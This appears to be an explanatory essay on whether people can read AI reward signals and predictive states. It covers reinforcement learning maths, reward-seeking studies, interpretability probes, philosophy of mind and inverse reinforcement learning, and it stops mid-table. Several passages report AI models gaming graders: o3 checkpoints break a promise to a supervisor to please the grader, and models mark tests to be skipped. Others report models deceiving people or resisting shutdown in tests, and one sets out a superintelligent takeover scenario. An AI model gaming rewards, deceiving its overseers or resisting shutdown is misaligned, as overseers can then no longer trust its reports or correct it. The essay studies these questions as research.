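# Whether humans can interpret the reward structures and predictive states of AI systems

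## What reward structures and predictive states are

The reward structure of an AI system is the set of numerical signals that shape the system during training, and whatever the system comes to represent about those signals. Its predictive states are the internal information it uses to predict what comes next. Researchers in interpretability, the branch of AI research concerned with what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do, study whether people can read either of them.

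A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. A language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Engineers don't write the weights by hand but choose a training procedure that sets them. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), therefore remarks that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

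### Five meanings of "reward"

Writers on AI use "reward" for at least five different things, so readers can easily mistake a finding about one for a finding about another. Suppose a company is training a language model to write computer programs.

The *reward function* is the rule that scores the model's behaviour during training. Here it might be a short script that runs each program against some tests and returns 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. Anyone with access to the training code can read that script, so humans can interpret reward in this sense.

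No such tests exist for qualities like clarity and politeness, so developers show people pairs of replies, record which one they prefer, and train a separate network, the *reward model*, to predict the preferences. It takes a prompt and a finished reply and returns a single number. The number is easy to read, but it is hard to tell why the reward model produced it, because the reward model is also a large network, about as opaque as the one it scores.

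A *value estimate* is a forecast of how much reward is still to come. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) summarizes a reward model with the question "How good is this whole answer?" and a value function with the question "How much reward remains from here?" The remaining reward depends on which model will complete the answer. A half-written program has a high value if the model completing it usually gets such programs right and a low value if it usually doesn't, so the correct estimate changes as training changes the model.

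A trained model may also contain *a representation of what will be rewarded*, which is information about how graders work, stored the same way as information about geography. For example, it might represent that graders of code tend to run hidden tests. This information can be false, and it can be present in the network without affecting anything.

The last item is the system's *goals*, the outcomes it steers towards across many situations, including ones that never came up in training. These can differ from everything above. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case in which a game-playing agent earned reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right, so someone who predicted its behaviour from a perfect reading of the reward function would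 have been wrong once the coin was moved.

### How reward changes a model

Reinforcement learning is training by reward. One of its simplest algorithms, REINFORCE, multiplies three quantities to get each adjustment to the weights:

change in weights = α × (r − b) × ∇ log π(a | s)

The policy π is the trained system seen as a rule for choosing actions, and π(a | s) is the probability it gives to action a in situation s. The last factor, the gradient of the logarithm of that probability, is the direction that moves the weights to make the action more likely. The reward is r, and the baseline b is roughly the expected reward, for instance the average over other attempts. The learning rate α sets the step size.

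In a toy example, a model answers a question with either A, which is right, or B, which is wrong, with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. Each answer has one adjustable score, and the probabilities depend on the difference between the scores through the softmax, the usual exponential formula. Here α is 1, far larger than in practice, and the baseline b is 0.2, the model's current average reward. If the model answers A, it gets a reward of 1, so r − b is 0.8. The gradient is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for A's score and −0.8 for B's. A's score therefore rises by 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, B's falls by the same amount, and the probability of A rises from 0.20 to about 0.47. If the model instead answers B, it gets a reward of 0, so r − b is −0.2, and the same calculation raises the probability of A to only about 0.21.

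The baseline makes the updates less noisy without biasing them. The gradient for A's score is 0.8 one time in five and −0.2 the other four times, which averages to zero, so subtracting a constant from the reward doesn't change the average update.

In this example, the network took in the question and produced two probabilities. The reward, the number 1, appeared only in the training program, which multiplied an adjustment to the weights by it and then discarded it. The network never received the reward as an input. A model could in principle be trained entirely this way without ever containing anything that represents reward.

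Working systems add to this core. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used successor, limits how far one batch of data can move the policy. Training on human preferences usually also subtracts a penalty when the model drifts from a frozen earlier copy of itself, so the r in the formula combines the reward model's score with this penalty. The source of the baseline matters most for interpretability. The pseudocode for REINFORCE in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, gets the baseline from a learned value function, and PPO likewise trains a value network alongside the policy. Other methods average the rewards of several attempts at the same prompt. A model trained this way has no component designed to estimate value, so anyone who wants to find such an estimate has to search for it inside the model.

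### Does a trained system want reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that systems trained by reinforcement learning generally won't come to pursue reward as their goal. He thought the word "reward" was misleading people, because in ordinary English a reward is something one wants, and he proposed "cognition-updater" as a replacement.

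If a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can, each press triggers an update that strengthens the computations active in the robot's network at that moment, which concern trash, cans and gripping. Even if the robot later becomes clever enough to represent the fact that the button triggers updates, it has no obvious reason to seize the button, because nothing in its history has strengthened button-seeking and its decisions still come from computations about trash. Turner therefore counts an agent as a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably chooses reward over finishing the task when it can't have both.

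Training selects for policies that collect a lot of reward, but Turner gives two reasons why it need not select for wanting reward. First, evolution selected for reproductive fitness and produced people who mostly care about other things. Second, if an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selecting for reward equally selects for reaching red objects. The second reason seems better, but if training gives the same reward to an agent that wants reward and an agent that wants red objects, it gives no assurance that the result is the harmless one.

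The argument has limits, some of which Turner states. A note added in 2023 restricts it to methods like REINFORCE and PPO, which adjust a policy directly and don't plan with a model of the world. Turner agrees that AIXI, an idealised theoretical agent, explicitly maximises reward. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* records a broader objection from the writer Gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a wide range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

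The argument is harder to sustain for language models. The trash robot learns about its button after its habits have formed, whereas a language model has usually read a great deal about reward functions and graders before it receives its first reward. Turner noted in 2022 that such pretraining alters the starting point "in a way which I have not yet tried to analyze". If computations about what a grader will check are already active when the reward arrives, Turner's own mechanism implies that the update can strengthen those too.

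There is now evidence that something like this happens. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader and its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The study examined checkpoints (saved intermediate copies) of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. In one anecdote, the prompt asked for an odd number but showed a scoring rule that favoured even numbers, and a late checkpoint answered 4.

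In their main experiment, the researchers left the prompt unchanged and trained two copies of a checkpoint on thousands of invented articles and memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents swap these preferences. Making the grader and leadership disagree addresses the possibility that a model that learns what the grader likes also infers that its developers like it. The researchers then gave the models a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when the grader in its training documents rewarded completion, and 9% when the grader rewarded honesty. The figures for an early checkpoint were 40% and 24%.

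That is a large effect, and it bears on the fourth meaning of reward in the list above, a representation of what will be rewarded. Its bearing on goals is less clear. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count a model as reward-seeking whether it treats the grader's approval as an end or as a means to something else, and they limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. So Turner seems to have been right that the training algorithm doesn't by itself make reward the goal, but the o3 results show that a model can still represent reward and act on it. Cheating alone doesn't show that a model is doing this. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model may score well by learning the narrow habit of marking difficult tests to be skipped, without any reasoning about graders. Distinguishing the two requires changing what the model represents or examining its internal workings.

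### Forecasting reward

Value estimates are more informative when tracked over time. Suppose a language model is solving a mathematics problem and earns a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The value at any point is then the probability that the model will get the answer right if it continues from there. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) uses this definition in its search for neurons that track value.

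Say the estimate starts at 0.5. The model spots a useful substitution and the estimate rises to 0.8. Then it drops a minus sign and the estimate falls to 0.2. The *reward prediction error*, also called the temporal-difference or TD error, is the change in expected reward from one step to the next:

error = reward received now + γ × (new estimate) − (old estimate)

Here γ discounts later rewards. Developers of language models generally set it to 1, which means no discounting. The model gets no reward before its final answer, so the first error is 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3 and the second is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. If the final answer is wrong, the reward is 0 and the last error is 0 − 0.2 = −0.2. The three errors add up to −0.5, which is the final reward of 0 minus the initial prediction of 0.5.

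The reward function gave one number at the end. The errors divide that number among particular steps, and the −0.6 goes to the step where the minus sign was lost. If a network computes something like this internally, a person who could read it would see, step by step, where an attempt went right or wrong.

### Forecasting text

Before any reinforcement learning, a language model spends most of its training on next-token prediction. Given some text, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and an update raises the probability of the token that actually came next. Doing this well can require more than memorizing common phrases, because the text often depends on unstated conditions. For example, the next move in a written record of a chess game depends on the positions of the pieces, which the record doesn't show directly.

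Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) give a small example in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. A machine prints a 0, then a 1, then either a 0 or a 1 at random, and repeats this forever. An observer sees only the digits and starts at an unknown point in the cycle. The hidden condition is the machine's place in the cycle, and the observer at first assigns each of the three places a probability of 1/3.

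Suppose the observer sees 0 and then 1. The machine must have just printed its fixed pair, so the next digit is random. If the observer instead sees 1 and then 0, either the 1 was fixed and the 0 was random, or the 1 was random and the 0 was fixed. By Bayes' rule, each possibility has probability 1/2. The next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 after either sequence, but the digit after that is certain to be 0 if the observer saw 0 and then 1, and is 1 with probability 3/4 if the observer saw 1 and then 0. An observer who kept only the next-digit forecast would therefore lose information needed to predict the digit after it.

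The observer's probabilities over places in the cycle form a *belief state*, a probability distribution over the hidden conditions that may be producing the observations. The more general *predictive state* is the information a system uses to forecast what comes next. Its exact version comes from computational mechanics, a theory of prediction that physicists developed from the late 1980s. *What Is a Macrostate?* defines two histories as belonging to the same state if and only if they lead to the same probabilities for all futures. *Generative sequence modeling for infinite memory processes via predictive states* (2026) traces the idea back to this work and applies it to current sequence models. These states are also minimal, by a theorem in *Computational Mechanics*. They can be computed from any other summary of the past that predicts equally well, so no such summary can contain less information.

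The theorem covers only perfect prediction. Real networks predict imperfectly and need not store a belief state in a form that people can find. However, they sometimes do, as Shai and colleagues found in experiments on small networks trained on machines of this kind.

### Looking inside, and what a successful look shows

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of layers. For each position in the text, each layer computes a list of numbers called an *activation*. The *residual stream* is the vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to, so it is the natural place to look for information passing through the network.

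A *probe* is a small model that a researcher trains to predict some fact from these activations, such as whether a statement is true. The simplest probes take a weighted sum of the numbers. Barez and colleagues date the heyday of probes to 2016–2019, when researchers built a large catalogue of what activations contain. To use a probe, someone must decide in advance what to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) requires less guidance. It learns a long list of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. People then try to work out what each feature responds to.

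*Steering* and *ablation* change a model's activations, whereas probes and autoencoders only observe them. To steer a model, a researcher adds a chosen direction to its activations and observes how its behaviour changes. *CBMAS* (2026) treats steering as a controlled intervention whose strength and layer can be varied systematically. In ablation, the researcher removes or zeroes part of an activation and checks what stops working.

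The interference is necessary because a probe's success shows only that information is present, not that the network uses it. The researcher trains the probe, and later parts of the network may have no equivalent that extracts the same information.

This happens in practice. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on a model's final layer recovered the right answer in 74% of trials where the model had chosen a wrong one from a set of candidates, about 37 times the chance rate. The opposite also occurs. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes image models that count objects. In their middle layers, replacing the activations for the parts of the image containing the objects with activations from another image changed the answer, although probes could recover little about the count. In the last layer, probes could read the count from those parts, but the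 same swap no longer changed the answer.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the individual features that a truth probe relies on also affect a model's answers. The probe was trained on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small Google model, which was instructed to answer factual questions deceptively. Using an autoencoder, the team ranked 16,384 features in two ways: by how closely each aligned with the probe, and by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to it. Only twelve features were in the top hundred on both lists. The team then ablated features by subtracting their contributions from the residual stream. Removing sixteen features from both lists flipped the model's answer on 13% of statements, and removing 54 flipped it on 27%. Removing features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped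 1%. On data held back from the ranking, the gap was narrower, at 12% against 8.5% for the probe-only features, so those features may affect the answer more than the first results suggest. Most flips went from "True" to "False" whether or not the statement was true, so the ablations changed the model's answers without making it reliably honest.

Any claim to have read a reward signal or a predictive state should therefore be tested in three ways. First, the reading should predict behaviour that wasn't used to produce it, because a probe that works only on the kind of text it was trained on may have learned the format. Second, changing the state should change behaviour in the way the reading implies. A drop in performance alone is weak evidence, since removing almost anything important makes a network worse at something. Third, the test should measure how much the reading leaves out. The autoencoder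 that Tiwari and colleagues used reproduced the activations with a normalised squared error of 0.21, so part of what the model was computing lay outside every feature they could have removed.

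## Philosophical arguments about understanding a different kind of mind

Philosophers were debating whether people can understand unfamiliar minds long before researchers began probing neural networks. Some of their arguments concern what it is like to be in a certain state, and others concern what the state represents and does. For example, when a language model's internal estimate of success drops, one question is whether the drop feels like anything to the model, and another is what the estimate is about and how it affects what the model does. Predicting behaviour and intervening on activations can help answer the second question, but they don't settle whether the model feels anything.

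### The lion and the bat

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote, "If a lion could talk we wouldn't be able to understand it." People often quote this to claim that we cannot understand some minds. Schroeder (2018), in *God, Lions, and Englishwomen*, argues that Wittgenstein was disputing only the idea that understanding someone consists in seeing what is inside them.

A male lion that takes over a pride may kill the cubs his predecessor fathered. If he could talk, he might tell us he was about to do this, but his behaviour would be as strange to us as before. In one manuscript, Wittgenstein followed his remark about the talking lion by saying that we wouldn't necessarily understand someone who expressed everything "within him", since he might get angry where we saw no reason to. Hanjo Glock instead takes the remark to mean that we could never learn a lion's language, but Schroeder replies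 that Wittgenstein wouldn't have called noises we could never learn to understand a language.

Wittgenstein also wrote that God, looking into our minds, could not have seen there whom we were speaking of. Schroeder explains this with the example of a man who suggests a game of chess. The rules vary by region, and the man knows which version he means, but he can't have run through all the rules in the three seconds it took him to speak. His meaning shows in what he could go on to say if someone asked.

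This is a problem for anyone who hopes to understand a network by listing everything active in it at one moment. But researchers can restart a network from exactly the same point thousands of times, ask a different follow-up question each time, and see how it continues, which they can't do with the chess player. So the argument seems to count against relying on a single snapshot and in favour of testing an interpretation across many situations, but it doesn't show that an AI system is impossible to understand.

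Wittgenstein also worried about understanding between people who don't share a way of life. A traveller can master the language of a strange country and still not understand its people. *If an alien could talk could we understand it* applies this to extraterrestrials and concludes that understanding their language would be logically possible, but their lives might differ so much from ours that mutual understanding never developed. Language models are an odd case, because they learned from human writing but don't eat, age or raise children. Wittgenstein's followers haven't settled how to think about them. In *Alone Together*, Beran mentions the view that nothing in principle stops language models from mastering language, since mastery consists in use, but also a caution that real use may involve more than the usage found in text.

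Thomas Nagel's 1974 paper *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* is about experience. Bats perceive much of the world through echoes, and a zoologist could learn everything about a bat's ears and brain without knowing what perceiving this way is like for the bat. Imagining oneself hanging upside down in an attic doesn't help, because it only gives an idea of what living that way would be like for a person.

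A zoologist can work out that a pattern of echoes encodes the distance to a moth, and predict which way the bat will turn, without knowing what it is like to be a bat. Nagel's argument does not rule out that kind of knowledge. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, makes a similar distinction for AI. He expects a record of a system's conscious states to be harder to produce than a record of its goals and beliefs, because the gap between computation and consciousness is much wider than the gap between computation and attitudes such as belief. It is also unclear whether a language model has any experiences, but a researcher can measure its value estimate without settling that question.

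### Concepts that people lack

An AI system might use concepts that humans don't have. Unlike Nagel's argument, this worry concerns what a state represents. Chalmers accepts that some contents may be impossible to express in our language, and suggests we might need new notation to capture them, perhaps imperfectly.

But people may be able to learn unfamiliar concepts. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein (2026) describe a small network that learned to add numbers that wrap around, like the hours on a clock. The network places the numbers on a circle and adds by moving around it. Few people would add that way on paper, but researchers already had the mathematics to describe it. Experimenters can directly test whether people can learn previously unknown concepts from a machine.

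The length of an explanation may be a more serious obstacle. According to one analysis that Goldstein and Levinstein cite, a network that plays the board game Othello chooses moves using thousands of rules, each covering a narrow case. Even if none of these rules involves an alien concept, a person who could understand any one of them might be unable to hold them all in mind.

Nagel thought that some facts about experience lie beyond human concepts, because grasping what an experience is like requires something close to the point of view of the creature having it. This reasoning doesn't obviously apply to an internal number that tracks the chance of solving a problem.

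### What makes an interpretation right

Interpretationists hold that an attribution of beliefs and desires is right if it best makes sense of what the system does. Donald Davidson developed one version in the 1970s under the name "radical interpretation". His interpreter meets a speaker of an unknown language and has only behaviour as evidence. But what people say depends on both what their words mean and what they believe. If a woman looks out at the rain and utters a sentence, it may mean "it is raining", or it may mean "it is sunny" and she is badly mistaken. Almost any translation could be made to fit unless the interpreter assumes something about the speaker's beliefs. Davidson's solution was the *principle of charity*, by which the interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right about obvious things.

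Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance* is the strategy of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. To predict a chess program, for example, one can ignore its code, treat it as a rational player that wants to win, and expect it to move a threatened queen. For Dennett, a system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts really does have beliefs and desires.

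Experimenters can measure a model's beliefs through its behavior. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests whether the beliefs people attribute to a model predict its choices in decision problems. The probabilities models state turn out to be fairly good measures of belief, especially in highly capable models, although decision problems cover only a small part of what people use these models for.

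DeVita argues in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that interpretationism ascribes too many mental states to artificial systems. A thermostat, for example, behaves as if it believed the room was at 60 degrees and wanted it at 70. Chalmers is willing to say that a thermostat has representations and goals in a thin sense, but not that it has beliefs and desires as people ordinarily understand them.

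Behaviour can also fit several interpretations. Someone who never opens a door may want to stay inside or may wrongly think the door is locked. Formal results show how badly this problem affects attempts to infer reward. Because behaviour alone is ambiguous, David Lewis gave the interpreter all the physical facts about the person in a 1974 reply to Davidson. Nobody has all these facts about a human being. Researchers with full access to a neural network come close, because they can record its weights, its activations, and what it does on any input they choose.

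Representationalists, such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, think that a system playing chess believes the queen is under threat only if it has an internal state that represents the threat and plays the right part in producing behaviour. Chalmers sorts theories of what makes a state represent something by their appeal to *information* and *use*. A state carries information about cats if it reliably occurs when cats are present. Its use is what it causes, such as talk about cats. Researchers can test for information with a probe and for use by steering the system.

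Chalmers reports that most philosophers think neither information nor use is enough alone. Information works well for perception but poorly for abstract concepts like democracy, while use works better for abstract concepts but often allows more than one interpretation. This is a philosophical reason to combine probes with interventions, in addition to the practical reason that probes can find information a network never uses.

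### Do language models have beliefs and desires?

Goldstein and Levinstein apply both accounts to language models. They begin with representation and collect five conditions from rival theories. A model's internal states should carry information about the world, affect its behaviour, take part in recognisable reasoning, share the structure of what they represent, and come from some process of selection.

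Their main example is Othello-GPT, a network that Li and colleagues (2023) trained on lists of Othello moves without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Probes on its activations identified whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. That satisfies the information condition, but the activations might contain only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned to compute the board from them. To test this, the experimenters edited the activations, for instance to turn a black square white, and the network's choice of moves changed to match the edited board. The network also did equally well in a quarter of the game's possibilities that had been left out of its training data, so memorisation is an unlikely explanation.

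As evidence of structure, Goldstein and Levinstein cite Patel and Pavlick's (2022) work on GPT-3, an early text-only model. Given examples that matched reddish colours to numerical codes, the model could find codes for blues, apparently because it had already learned from text how colours relate to one another. The selection condition bears more directly on reward. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training selects weights somewhat as evolution selects traits, although training adjusts weights specifically to reduce error, while mutation is random. If they are right, what a state represents depends partly on what training selected it for, so someone interpreting a network would have a reason to study its reward function as well as its activations.

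Some philosophers conclude that language models represent the world. It is harder to show that the models have beliefs and desires, because those also require stable dispositions to act. Some of the best evidence for such dispositions comes from coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs. They split a large job into parts, test their work, and change the plan when something fails. It is natural to describe this behavior in terms of what the agent wants and what it thinks is in the code.

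There are also reasons to doubt that a model has goals of its own. The user supplies the goal, and each session usually starts with no memory of earlier ones. Training and instructions may also have left the model with competing tendencies rather than one coherent set of desires. Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious objection. If rewording a question changes what a model does, it is hard to say that the model was pursuing one goal.

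One of their two replies is that every session creates a new agent, so the one playing chess wants to win and the one writing poetry has no interest in chess. In the abstract of a seminar, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers similarly identifies the thing we talk to with a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation. On this view we can still attribute desires, but doing so is less useful, because what an auditor learns about one session's agent may not hold for the next.

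The other reply is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, lies behind the varied behaviour. This would be more useful if true, but almost any behaviour can be described as an attempt to please the user. To be useful, the proposal has to predict what the model will do when someone changes its beliefs about what pleases the user. Højmark and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on OpenAI's o3, but they changed the model's beliefs about its grader instead.

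Others think there is less to explain. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that AI systems have the kind of intentionality people attribute to them. According to the overview, even if a model produces words by using a mapping between its internal states and the world, it doesn't follow that the model uses the mapping intentionally. That seems right about minds, but it doesn't affect the narrower claim that some internal states carry content and influence behaviour, which is most of what an interpreter of value estimates or forecasts needs. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether these models have beliefs and desires. They expect representationalists to find the question easier to settle for models than for people, because researchers have better access to the models' internals.

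### Reading attitudes as well as concepts

Chalmers thinks much current interpretability research stops too early. Finding that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a system doesn't show whether the system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Identifying the complete proposition isn't enough either, because the system might believe it, want it to be true, think it fairly likely, or be supposing it for the sake of argument. Philosophers call these relations to a proposition *propositional attitudes*. Chalmers calls explaining a system in terms of them *propositional interpretability*.

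A researcher might find a direction in a model's activations that becomes active when the text concerns a high score. The model could be predicting a high score, aiming at one, or only reading about one. Labeling the direction a "reward feature" doesn't distinguish these cases, even though the difference affects what the model will do.

Chalmers proposes *thought logging* as a long-term goal. This would involve a system that takes in the computational facts about an AI and lists the AI's attitudes over time. In his example, the log for a chess program lists the goal of winning, then a judgment, held with probability 0.8, that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move, and then the move. A complete log is impossible, since anything that believes one proposition arguably believes endless trivial consequences of it. The log would have to include only the attitudes that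 are active at the time, or only the most important ones.

None of the methods Chalmers reviews comes close. Probes need examples for which the researcher already knows the right answer. Such examples are easy to get for the state of an Othello board but not for a model's goals, which are what the researcher is trying to discover. Sparse autoencoders can find features nobody was looking for, but these are mostly concepts, and it isn't clear how to tell which concepts belong together in a proposition. Feng and colleagues (2024) made some progress on this problem with probes that could identify a name and a country and detect that the model had combined them into the proposition that Greg lives in Italy. A model's written reasoning is in whole sentences and sometimes states goals outright, but it can omit or misstate what the model is doing.

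Attitudes may also be the wrong thing to log. Two networks might get the same log entry, such as "believes that the file is safe", although one checked the file's contents and the other relied on its name. They would judge a dangerous file with an innocent name differently. Chalmers suggests adding the reasons and mechanisms behind each attitude where possible. He thinks an account of the algorithm will often give better predictions than attitudes do, but he defends using attitudes because people can follow explanations in those terms, and such explanations give reasons for what a system did.

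### Are the motives of AI systems alien?

The AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that the motives of AI systems will be very strange. Joe Carlsmith summarises their argument in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* They claim that current methods produce systems with a tangle of alien drives that happened to lead to rewarded behaviour in training, that the world such a system would most want contains almost nothing humans value, and that a superintelligent system could take over and create that world.

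The first step resembles Alex Turner's point about red objects, but Turner concluded that a system need not want reward. Yudkowsky and Soares draw the more pessimistic conclusion that it could want almost anything instead.

Carlsmith is less sure that the motives of AI systems will be alien. Evolution could not have made humans care directly about inclusive genetic fitness, because until recently no human had the concept. Language models are trained on vast amounts of human writing early on, so they plausibly have concepts such as honesty and helpfulness before developers begin to reward them for acting on them. Those concepts can then shape their motives. This makes human-like motives more likely but doesn't guarantee them, because a model can have the concept of honesty without being motivated by it.

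Joe Carlsmith also points to evidence from existing systems. Researchers often find internal representations that make sense to people, although they may be finding the ones they know how to look for. Good behaviour has also carried over fairly well to new situations. In a December 2025 talk, Carlsmith complained that people had treated the bizarre behaviour of Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, as evidence that alignment is hard, but hadn't counted the lack of similar cases since then as evidence against that view. When models had deceived people or resisted shutdown in tests, he thought their goals were mostly recognisable, such as finishing a task or surviving. He hadn't yet seen a model scheme because it wanted something utterly foreign to humans. This is a fair reason to doubt confident claims that AI systems are alien, but it is rather weak evidence that they are human-like, since observers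 are more likely to notice goals they recognise.

Carlsmith grants that the motives of current systems may well be strange, but he disagrees more about what this implies. He agrees that it would be disastrous to let an AI with slightly wrong values optimise the whole future as hard as it could, but thinks developers should instead build systems that follow instructions and refuse to go rogue. An AI could refuse for somewhat inhuman reasons and still refuse every time it mattered. He compares this to image classifiers, which are reliable enough for many real uses even though they can mistake a doctored picture of a gorilla for a school bus, an error no person would make.

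An audience member at the talk raised what may be the best objection to this comparison. An image classifier only handles the pictures it is given, while a capable agent searches for the best available option, and a hard search tends to turn up unusual options on which two nearly identical sets of values can disagree badly. Carlsmith agreed that this was a concern. He hoped that a flat refusal to take certain actions would hold up better than a goal the system tries to maximise, just as an honest person refuses to lie rather than trying to minimise the number of lies in the world. But he accepted that a system with long-term aims might look for a way around its own refusals.

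Carlsmith and his opponents agree more than they seem to on the narrower question of whether people can understand such a system. He says alien motives would make it harder for humans to predict how a system will behave in a new case. If he is right, a system might be safe enough to use even though nobody understands it well.

### The human reward system

Neuroscience makes the contrast between human and AI motives less sharp. AI motives might seem harder to understand because a numerical training signal shaped them, whereas human motives come with emotions that people can feel and describe. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) drew on recordings from dopamine neurons in monkeys. The firing of these neurons closely matched the reward prediction error used in reinforcement learning.

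In this example, a drop of juice is worth 1 and there is no discounting. A monkey that isn't expecting juice has an estimate of 0, so when the juice arrives the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = +1, and the neurons fire in a burst. After the monkey has learned that a light comes before the juice, the light raises its estimate from 0 to 1, so the burst now comes with the light. When the juice follows, the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and the neurons keep firing at their usual rate. If no juice follows the light, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, and firing drops at the moment the juice was due. In 2009, Zaghloul and colleagues reported related responses in humans, recorded with electrodes in patients having surgery for Parkinson's disease.

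People don't notice this signal as such. Someone can say that they are disappointed, but researchers needed electrodes and a theory from computer science to discover that cells in the midbrain were comparing successive forecasts of reward. People still understood one another reasonably well before 1997, so a hidden reward signal can't be enough to make a mind unintelligible.

People can interpret each other partly because they have similar bodies and needs. Davidson's principle of charity works best when the interpreter can guess what the other person is likely to notice and want. Language models share our writing, and with it our concepts of emotion, but not our bodies or needs. A monkey's brain also computes its own prediction errors, while a language model need not compute anything similar.

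Even a perfect recording of dopamine wouldn't show what caused each burst, which can follow either unexpected juice or a light that predicts juice. Someone who could read only a language model's prediction errors would have the same problem. They would know when outcomes were better or worse than predicted, but would need other evidence to identify the model's goal.

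## Inferring a reward function from behaviour

An observer who can't read a system's internals might try to infer its reward function from its behaviour. This is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. Given a policy, or recordings of it in action, the observer searches for a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

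Ng and Russell found that many different reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. In the extreme case, the reward is always 0, which makes every policy optimal and is therefore consistent with any behaviour. They proposed choosing the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This heuristic excludes the zero reward, but it doesn't guarantee that the chosen reward function is the true one.

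### Different rewards, same behaviour

A year earlier, Ng, Harada and Russell had worked out how to alter a reward function without changing which policy is best. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), they assign each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and replace the reward R for moving from s to s′ with

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The potentials can be any numbers at all.

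Suppose a robot starts in a hall and must end at a guest's table. It can go straight there or through the kitchen, where it picks up coffee. Let γ be 0.9 and the potentials be 1 for the hall, 10 for the kitchen and 0 for the table.

| Move | R | R′ |
|---|---|---|
| Hall to table | 2 | 2 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = 1 |
| Hall to kitchen | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 |
| Kitchen to table | 5 | 5 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −5 |

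Under R, the kitchen route is worth 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and the direct route is worth 2. Under R′, the kitchen route is worth 8 + 0.9 × (−5) = 3.5 and the direct route is worth 1. Each route is worth 1 less under R′, which is the potential of the hall, so the kitchen route is still better by 2.5. The kitchen's potential cancels out because the robot gains it on entering and loses it on leaving.

Someone who read R would conclude that the robot is rewarded for serving coffee, while someone who read R′ would conclude that it is rewarded for reaching the kitchen and penalised for serving. No amount of watching an optimal robot could show which reader was right.

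This ambiguity is fairly harmless to someone who only wants to predict the robot, because shaping preserves the best policy in every environment. Other ambiguities are worse. For example, a reward function that gives 1 for entering the kitchen and 0 for everything else also sends the robot through the kitchen. But if someone locks the door between the kitchen and the table, a robot optimising R will go straight to the table, while a robot optimising the kitchen reward will still go to the kitchen. An observer could tell the two reward functions apart by watching the robot in more than one building.

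*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test for whether ambiguity in an inferred reward function matters. The ambiguity doesn't matter if all the reward functions that even unlimited data couldn't distinguish would give the same answer in the intended application. The test also applies to the human preference comparisons that developers use to train reward models, since two different reward functions can rank every pair of outcomes identically.

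### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

So far the robot has always chosen well, but people and language models don't always do so. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) study the case where the observer doesn't know how rational the agent is. They wrote about inferring human preferences, but the mathematics applies to any policy.

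One way to describe an agent is as a reward function and a *planner*. The reward function specifies what the agent is trying to achieve, and the planner turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all of the agent's skill, bias and error. The observer sees only the policy and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

Their first result is that this can't be done uniquely. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns the reward function into the policy. The one-line proof is to let the planner ignore the reward function and always output the policy. Here are three ways to split the robot's decision in the hall.

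| Planner | Reward for going to the kitchen | Reward for going straight to the table | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Kitchen |
| Anti-rational: takes the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Kitchen |
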